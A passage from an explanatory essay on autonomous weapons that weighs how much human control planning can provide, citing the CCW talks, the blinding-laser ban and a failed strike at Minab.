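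Some limits also sacrifice more military advantage than others. A commander who forbids her drones to search a busy road gives up some targets but reduces the risk that they attack her own trucks. A ban on targeting people gives up more and brings less direct military benefit, so it depends more on rivals accepting it too. Treaties have sometimes secured that acceptance, as when states banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them. Armies already rely on autonomous weapons, at least in Ukraine.

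### Control at the planning stage

The last objection is that people don't need control during an attack if they have planned it properly. The Pentagon's phrase "meaningful human command" fits this view. Türkiye's statement is compatible with it, and the chair of the UN talks asked delegates in 2025 whether people could exercise control before a system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

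Scholars also disagree about what counts as meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one view that NATO's existing targeting procedures can preserve it, and another that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Their own account, which fully adopts neither view, allows someone to exercise control from a distance, through design and planning, as long as the whole system still responds when relevant facts change.

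When the person acts therefore matters less than how much can change between the plan and the strike. For a short attack on warships in an empty stretch of sea, good planning may be enough. But an officer who sends a drone along a public road for a day cannot know in advance, however well she plans, who will be driving there that evening.

Planning can also fail before anything changes on the battlefield. The Minab strike involved lawyers, imagery specialists and a commander, about as much command at the planning stage as any proposal would require, but nobody looked at a recent picture of the building to check what it was.
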